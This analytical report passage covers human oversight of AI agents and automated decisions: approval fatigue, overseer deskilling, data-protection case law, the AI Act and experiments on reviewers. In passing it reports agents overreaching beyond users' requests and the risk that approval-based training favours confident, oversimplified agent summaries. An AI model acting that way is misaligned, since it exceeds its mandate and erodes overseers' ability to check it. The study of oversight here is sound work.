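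Auto mode therefore no longer asks users to approve each command, the decision they made worst, and leaves them the decisions they understand best. It also means that a damaging command may run without anyone having looked at it. Prompts at least put a name on the approval, though this did not always help the user. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn against creating a moral crumple zone by putting people into a chain of agents merely to absorb liability. A programmer who clicks through 200 prompts a day is in much the same position, because if one of those commands wiped the database, the record would show that she approved it.

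Tomašev and colleagues want systems to demand more effort from users when the risk is higher. Routine, reversible steps would go ahead without interruption, while uncertain or serious ones would require the person to give a reason or act manually. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests prompts show whether an action can be undone. Both ideas would help users concentrate on the few prompts that matter, if the software can tell which ones those are. If it misjudges a dangerous action as routine, the action would go ahead without the user seeing it.

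### Do agents weaken the people who supervise them?

Fewer prompts may reduce fatigue, but they could also worsen the loss of skill that comes from lack of practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument about this problem to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user has to finish her own task while also checking the agent that is doing it for her. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. (The 39% of plans that users reject is only partly reassuring, since the agent may not follow even a good plan.) The user also gets out of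 practice because she writes less code herself, and beginners may never learn enough to notice an error.

They add that this could affect the agents themselves, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using what people approve. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make users check even less. Counting every approval in Anthropic's experiment as a sign of good behaviour would have marked 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as good.

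The first part of this argument is well supported, at least for fatigue and shortcuts, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is quite different from supervising a coding agent. They describe the training loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

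Separating fatigue from loss of skill would also help. Fatigue should pass after a rest, while loss of skill would happen even if the agent never asked for approval. A classifier that removes the prompts deals with fatigue but not with loss of skill. It may speed up that loss, because a user who never sees the commands has no chance to learn what they do.

How much this matters depends on how much skill supervision requires. In Anthropic's analysis, sessions with apparent novices at the task met the strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. An expert who slipped to an intermediate level would apparently succeed almost as often. But the test measures whether users got what they wanted, and spotting a rare and dangerous mistake may require much deeper knowledge.

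Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They also discuss the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and reply that people rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.

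The proposed remedies include stating in advance what the agent may do without approval, and letting it complete a whole unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. Employers would also schedule breaks and have staff regularly do the work without AI. Reviewing related changes together seems especially promising for software because it resembles the code review that many developers already do carefully, but it works only for actions that somebody can still reverse at the end.

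### Setting goals and limits in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further and propose that people exercise much of their judgement before the agent starts. The person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand back to a person. The agent works within these terms. Afterwards, the person in charge inspects what it did and revises the terms.

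They illustrate the advantage with an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier commitment. Most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern, but she could read every approval prompt carefully, approve each refusal, and still not notice it. She needs to tell the agent beforehand that supervising students matters, and to review the week as a whole.

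An army also decides in advance when it chooses a threshold for Lavender and accepts an error rate of one in ten. Baum and colleagues also require the person to check the results and change the terms, and the agent to hand over the cases that those terms identify as needing a human. If a high-risk agent can't be made to work this way, they think its deployment should wait. Rules set in advance also suit software better than air strikes, because a programmer can restore a file from a backup and learn from the mistake.

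But people may not be willing to decide much in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, and a second group had an AI model review the actions. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

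The group that set its own rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. Yan points out that the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show exactly why the rules did worse. People who had set rules may have felt already protected.

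Judging from the number of rules and actions, the rule-setting group in Yan's study seems to have blocked about 40% of the overreach, which would put individual approval at about 60% and the AI reviewer at about 54%. People reviewing each action therefore did at least as well as the AI. They also did far better than Anthropic's testers, at 13.6%, probably because Yan's task was much easier. It had only 18 actions, more than a third of them overreaching, and the prompts described them in plain language. Anthropic's testers faced a single bad command among many technical ones, which is closer to a programmer's normal work.

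Many developers who wrote their own rules in Claude Code allowed almost anything, while Yan's participants mostly put off deciding. Neither group used the rules to set firm limits. Even firm limits may not be enough, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something outside the task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes. For example, a rule that lets an agent delete files in a project folder doesn't specify which files the user still needs.

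Baum and colleagues accept that their approach could produce an illusion of control. A company could write an impressive set of rules, schedule regular inspections and change nothing as a result. They think their requirements would at least make this pretence easier to recognise. A fairly simple check is to see whether the rules have ever changed after an inspection. If an agent has handled thousands of cases and nobody has revised a rule, probably nobody is reading the records.

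They also propose that the person who sets the terms should answer for any harm within her area of responsibility, even if she did nothing wrong. Answering means giving an explanation, and she deserves blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. If her terms were reasonable and the system failed to follow them, the company that provided it must answer too. This is fairer than holding a programmer responsible for one click among 200, because she had time to think about the terms. But it relies on other people remembering that an explanation is not an admission of guilt, which may be hard after a serious accident.

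## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Many laws require a human to take part when a bank or an employer uses software to make decisions about people. The most widely copied rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example.

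An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a program refuses two loan applications, and a bank employee clicks "confirm" on the second without reading it. Read literally, the article protects only the first applicant. The employee's click didn't affect the decision, but it counts as human involvement, so the second applicant can't use the article to demand a human review or contest the result.

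### The test of authority and competence

European regulators anticipated rubber-stamping before the GDPR applied. The main guidance is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on data protection. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that the reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

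This test covers authority well and understanding partly. It covers time only indirectly, since nobody can assess all the relevant data in a few seconds. It doesn't cover incentives, so a case manager like those at naviHealth, who could lose their jobs for straying too far from the software's predictions, might still pass it.

The guidelines also warn that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, and the UK's data protection regulator has given a similar warning (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). This is a poor test because the rate of agreement reveals little about the quality of the review, and an office could lower the rate just by telling staff to overrule the system in a few more cases.

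### When a credit score is the decision

The guidelines are only advisory, so the courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a related question about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

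The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the rules if only the lender counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would have the information OQ wanted but no duty under these rules to provide it. The lender couldn't explain the score, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. This applies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person, according to Michalsons, a law firm. A low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so it didn't matter that humans at the bank might have been involved, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes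 it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

This approach makes it harder to avoid the law by having a person sign off on the result, because what matters is how far the score determines the outcome. If a bank employee has full authority to ignore a score but almost never does, the score may still count as the decision.

However, it is unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score to meet the "strongly" standard. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. In another case, the parties might have to prove how the scores are used, and lenders hold most of the evidence. A high refusal rate doesn't show that employees follow the score blindly, but that matters less here because OQ needed an explanation to find out whether her score was wrong. It would make little sense to require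 her to prove the mistake before she could get one.

The CJEU sent her case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allows this kind of scoring.

### Two views of the same review at Uber

A dispute between Uber and four drivers tested human review more directly. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, and two employees on a risk team then had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The drivers argued that the software had really made the decision.

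The drivers lost at first. The lower court accepted Uber's explanation of its procedure and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków risk team was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

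The lower court relied on Uber's description of the review and found the procedure meaningful, while the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees had done and found the procedure symbolic. The appeal judges' approach is much better, because almost any company can describe a sound procedure. Requiring two employees to agree is also less strict than it sounds, since both may be reading the same software output.

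The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made human intervention plausible enough for the court. An interview can reveal facts the software lacks, but an employer could briefly interview everyone it intends to dismiss and never change its mind. The interview is therefore weaker evidence of real oversight than it seems.

The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified refusing to explain its automated decisions. In October 2023, Uber faced 584,000 euros in penalty payments for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

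In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has appealed. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

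The fine was for having no human involved, which is easier to prove than symbolic involvement. A regulator can show from a company's systems that no human took part, but to prove that a person's role was only symbolic, it needs to know what she read, how long she spent and whether she ever changed anything. A company that wants to avoid a similar fine may therefore add a person to the process without giving her much to do.

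### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act tries to describe the overseer's job in advance, mainly through two articles on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, access to public benefits and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people.

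Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | How many malfunctions she should detect |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Whether awareness makes her rely on it less |
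| Interpret the output correctly | How anyone tests whether she does |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | What happens to her if she does this often |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | How much time she has to do so |

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police, migration and border control.

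Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This goes further than the GDPR's guidelines, since "support" could include enough time. But it also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures. It sets no maximum caseload or minimum catch rate, and it doesn't ban productivity targets. A benefits office could train its clerk well, give her an override button and still send her 400 claims a day. A regulator might say that she lacks the necessary support, but the office would have a fair chance of winning that argument.

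In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to comply with the requirement, how to enforce it or who the overseer is. She is right about compliance and the overseer's identity. Enforcement is clearer, because a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But a regulator needs a standard for judging an overseer, and the two articles don't provide a measurable one. McClune also gives an example of why training and authority may not be enough. OpenAI reportedly used contractors to grade its models' answers, and several lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

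None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, anyone challenging an automated decision in the EU has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

### Britain and California

The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it in the UK version with four new articles, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU has left that test to guidance and the courts. Because the UK has put it into law, signing off on a decision without reading it should no longer be enough to count as human involvement.

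The new articles do little to define "meaningful". Anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. With Parliament's approval, the responsible minister can make regulations that treat particular cases as having or lacking meaningful involvement. The minister could use this power to require that a reviewer see the whole file, or to declare that a quick check is enough.

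The UK has also made full automation easier. In the EU, an organisation can fully automate a significant decision only under one of the three exceptions. In the UK, it generally doesn't need an exception, as long as it informs the person and lets her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. British law therefore has a stricter test for human involvement, but failing it has weaker consequences. This may reduce rubber-stamping, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it.

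In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. As with "solely" in Amsterdam, it is unclear from the word "alone" what a manager has to do before her agreement counts. California's law on health insurance denials at least lists what the doctor must consider.

Spatola points to four other American states, Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, where new rules for government AI combine human review with inventories of systems and assessments of their effects. He warns that human review can become "procedural theater" if officials only ask whether a person could technically have intervened. He also cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls.

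### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that better wording would help much. His 2022 law journal article examines 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three are proposed or enacted laws, eight are guidance, and ten concern either risk scores in criminal justice or the Allegheny screening tool. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

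Green first claims that people can't do what any of these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade and hardly matter in courts or child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision anyway.

People in these settings already have discretion, but he finds that they tend to use it badly. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises the number in jail. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

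"Meaningful" oversight usually means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and consider everything relevant. But Green argues that many officials can already disagree, that explanations can make people trust a system more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check. The last point is a problem for the AI Act, which expects overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system.

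Green's second claim is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough to do so.

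Oversight rules also shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the software. Yet he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but if the error rate is that high, the decision to rely on them to catch false matches also deserves scrutiny.

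Green's evidence supports scepticism about human oversight better than the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. He acknowledges that the Pittsburgh screeners overrode many of the tool's errors, and the Swedish breast screening trial has since shown that experts can work well with AI when a programme gives them the right task. Whether an override is harmful also depends partly on what the decision-maker is supposed to achieve. A judge who detains someone with a low score may be biased, or she may know about a threat to a witness that is not reflected in the score. The racial disparities are harder to defend this way.

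### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before a government agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to write a report answering two questions.

The agency would first have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm is, and Green would put facial recognition by police among them. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion, a trustworthy algorithm could make it mostly or entirely on its own. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the only available algorithm is unreliable, humans alone should make it. In cases between these two, humans would keep deciding unless good research showed that the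 algorithm improved their decisions.

The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm, and to assume that they can't unless tests showed otherwise. Green suggests testing this first with laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the officials afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

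In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and decide whether to approve the algorithm. For local governments, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which officials publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

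The proposal would require evidence of what the AI Act leaves unmeasured. It would have exposed nominal oversight in some of the systems described so far. A Polish job centre, for example, would have had to show that clerks could recognise a wrong profile before it caused anyone to lose help. The experiments with mammograms and coding agents show that researchers can run such tests at a reasonable cost.

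Green's process has weaknesses too. People in a short test may be more alert than officials who have used a tool for years, so later monitoring matters more than the initial approval. It would help to test whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure, as Spatola recommends. A city council could also rubber-stamp a long technical report as easily as a clerk rubber-stamps a claim, particularly if the vendor supplied most of the evidence. Finally, Green designed the process for governments. Companies such as Cigna and Uber have no council to approve their software, so a similar rule for them would need a regulator with enough staff to read their reports.

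If an agency keeps its old process while it gathers evidence, it also keeps the biases of the people who run that process, who don't have to pass a test first. Green replies that an agency can reform in other ways without adopting the algorithm. This is true, but an agency that rejects a tool may carry on as before.

### Why the right to contest may be worth keeping

One can accept most of Green's evidence and still want a person involved, because his studies mainly measure accuracy, and a reviewer may also be there to hear objections and give reasons. Even an official who rarely improves on a program's accuracy can tell a driver what he is accused of and listen to his answer, a chance that three of the four Uber drivers never got.

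Contesting a decision can also improve accuracy, because it gives the reviewer new information and changes which cases she sees. Suppose again that a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones she sees and wrongly changes 10% of the right ones. If she reviews everything, she corrects 25 and wrongly changes 95, which leaves 120 errors, more than twice the program's 50. If people contest 20 of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones, and she reviews only those, she corrects 10 and wrongly changes 2, which leaves 42 errors.

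She would also have more time for each case. At 72 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 20 hours. If she spent those 20 hours on 40 contested cases, she would have half an hour for each and would probably do better.

Green replies that the right to human intervention puts the burden on people after a decision has already harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use it. In the example, nobody contested 30 of the 50 errors. Hardly anyone contests an error in their favour, and some people can't tell that an error has occurred. For example, a woman whom Spanish police wrongly rate at low risk may believe the rating. Appeals therefore work best alongside audits of the decisions nobody contests.

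The right also applies only to solely automated decisions, both in Article 22 and in its British replacement, so people lose it if a human took a meaningful part in the original decision. But a human can take part conscientiously and still miss the program's mistake. It would make more sense to let people contest any significant decision based on an algorithm's output, even if a human approved it. Article 86 of the AI Act will partly address this by entitling people to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions, including those a human approved, but it doesn't oblige the deployer to reconsider the decision.

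### Who should pay for a missed error

Changing who is liable for mistakes could also make oversight more than nominal. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should regulate the human and the machine as one system, not just add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses. They also want lawmakers to choose the human's role deliberately. The role matters for liability, because it is unreasonable to hold a person liable for missing a technical fault if her role is to hear objections. Someone also has to make sure that a person whose role is to correct errors is able to correct them.

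The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers part of this problem. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows it is likely.

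One provision relevant to moral crumple zones keeps the manufacturer liable to the victim for all of the harm when a defect and another person's mistake cause it together. If defective software and a hurried radiologist both miss a tumour, the manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the radiologist, although it may be able to recover some of the money from her or the hospital under national law. The protection is weaker when the overseer is also the victim. A driver who is hurt while ignoring the road in a partly automated car may receive less because of his own fault.

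The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover a refused loan or a driver's lost income when nobody has suffered such harm, so it would not have helped OQ or the Uber drivers. It also focuses on manufacturers, so a hospital or employer is not liable under it just for using a sound product badly by giving reviewers too little time. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue both developers and deployers of AI for carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025.

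The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they control most of what makes oversight effective. They set reviewers' caseloads and targets, choose what appears on the screen, and decide whether anyone audits approvals. They also keep the money that faster review saves. If they had to pay for the errors reviewers miss, they would have less financial incentive to cut a review from ten minutes to 72 seconds.

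Employers in many countries already have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. But the victim generally has to show that an employee was negligent, so the trial focuses on the conduct of the employee who reviewed the AI's output, even if the employer pays. Direct liability for the deployer would let the victim argue that the review could not have worked, no matter who did it.

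There are reasonable objections to making deployers pay for errors their reviewers miss. A deployer may know little about how a model works, as the lenders who bought SCHUFA's scores did, and could have to pay for a defect it had no way to find. Small clinics might avoid useful tools because they can't afford the liability. Reviewers who never face consequences might take less care. Deployers might also watch reviewers more closely and punish them for mistakes, or remove them if the software does better alone. Removing a reviewer would be an improvement if she was there only to correct errors, but not if she was the only person an applicant could talk to.

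Most of these objections concern how to divide liability, and they don't justify leaving it with the reviewer. A deployer could recover money from the developer when the model was at fault, and a reviewer who watches television instead of the road can still be held responsible for that. A sensible compromise would presume the deployer responsible for an error its reviewer missed, unless it can show that the reviewer had the information, authority and time to catch it. The Amsterdam appeal judges used similar reasoning when they expected Uber to show what its employees had done. An insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches without opening them would have trouble producing that evidence.

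## Tested ways of improving human review

A deployer required to show that its reviewers can catch errors would need to test them. Researchers have tested both human review and ways to improve it, and the easiest improvements have mostly worked poorly.

### Does adding a reviewer help?

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether decisions get better or worse when a person can change them. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each American student, such as favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. They could take a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, and the other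 could change it.

Letting participants change the model's prediction made them more likely to choose the model over the person. Those who couldn't change it chose the model 66% of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could. Participants who could change the prediction also felt more confident in the answers they submitted, but those answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the other group. The difference is small but statistically significant.

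These reviewers changed 63% of the predictions, even though the recommended number was already in the answer box, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But they were slightly less likely to change the worst predictions, those off by at least 26 percentiles (60%, against 64% for the rest), and they changed them by less. This is probably because they had only the nine facts the model had already used. A student who did far better than her background suggested looked the same on the screen as one who didn't. Her maths teacher might have known the difference, so the result applies mainly to reviewers who have no expertise and no information of their own.

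Experienced professionals can also make results worse when the system is better than they are. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical work tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experts in the same field graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. The average with AI stayed at about 4.35 whichever model people used, while the models' own answers scored from about 3.3 to more than 6, so people improved on the weakest models but did worse than the strongest.

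Participants were doing a task with a chatbot's help rather than checking a finished answer, so this was not strictly a trial of review. Some may have asked the model about only part of the task and never seen the answer that would have earned a 6. But a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so anyone who had a strong model's full answer would probably have gained by handing it in unchanged. Participants who didn't do so either never obtained such an answer or didn't recognise how good it was.

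A reviewer may also be there to prevent discrimination, which accuracy doesn't measure. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test of such oversight by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans a little. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

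Participants followed both programs to the same small degree. Even when a program clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Yet the advice still affected their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair program removed this tendency, while the generic one reversed it and also turned choices against Italians. So people can reject enough of a program's advice to look independent in a log of overrides and still pass on its bias, because a slight push in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

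Given results like these, Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that lawmakers should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm. Green would require similar proof from government agencies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible standards for this proof. The strictest is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To test this, a deployer has to try the person, the AI and the two together on the same kind of cases. Many companies that promise human review have probably never tried the software on its own.

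### Written explanations

If reviewers accept bad advice because they don't understand it, an obvious remedy is to explain it. Language models can easily write a paragraph of reasons for any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this remedy in a Harvard-led field experiment. Its 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 early-stage ideas. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendation, and a third also read its reasons.

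Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. The written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation. The study's most quoted figure, that evaluators were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, applies to evaluators with AI in general and doesn't measure the effect of the reasons.

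The reasons may not have raised overall agreement by much. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, puts agreement at roughly 75% with or without them, and at 54% among evaluators who never saw the AI's view. If that is right, the reasons mainly affected which recommendations people accepted. That would fit a newer version of the study, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), in which the reasons made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject. As a result, evaluators turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have let through. The researchers think evaluators relied on the reasons instead of checking for themselves. The panel could have been wrong about some of these ideas, since nobody waited to see which succeeded.

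Other experiments also find that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In a large experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026) found that written explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions, with no real gain in accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found the same for explanations that a model writes after answering and for its step-by-step reasoning.

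*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval: no effect to 33%). But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain doesn't show that explanations helped them find the AI's mistakes.

Reviewers' accuracy can rise even if they don't get better at finding mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example rejects half of a program's 50 wrong recommendations and 10% of its 950 right ones, leaving 120 errors. If a fluent explanation makes her reject half as many of each, she accepts 37.5 wrong recommendations and rejects 47.5 right ones, on average, leaving 85 errors. She is more accurate because she interferes less, but she now catches only a quarter of the program's errors, so the explanation has made her worse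 at the job if the office wants her to catch them.

Explanations can also draw the reviewer's attention away from the work under review. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they considered an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. When the AI gave reasons, people looked more at the reasons and less at the plan. They said they liked having the reasons, but did not accept significantly more or fewer suggestions, or feel more confident in their decisions.

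The most promising version gives arguments for and against the AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust*, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw both. This makes sense, because a reviewer who reads opposing arguments has to decide between them instead of simply agreeing with a single persuasive one. However, reviewers have more to read for every case, and the system has to find the best argument against its own answer, which may be hard if the decisive fact is missing from its data.

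An explanation can also help if it reveals something the reviewer would object to. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to overrule the AI when an explanation revealed that it had marked down women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. So if a bank gives loan officers with sales targets a "show reasons" button, they may rarely press it.

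### Telling reviewers that a score came from AI

Labels are easy to change, and reviewers may treat the same advice differently depending on where they think it came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. Some experts saw a score that was too harsh, and others saw one that was too lenient. The experts then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the objective one.

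When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected score was 22% further from the right mark if they thought the original came from an AI rather than a colleague. For example, an expert who would have ended up 10 points off after correcting a colleague would have ended up about 12 points off after correcting an AI. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference. The harsh score seems to have made the AI look more capable, which explained more than half of the effect.

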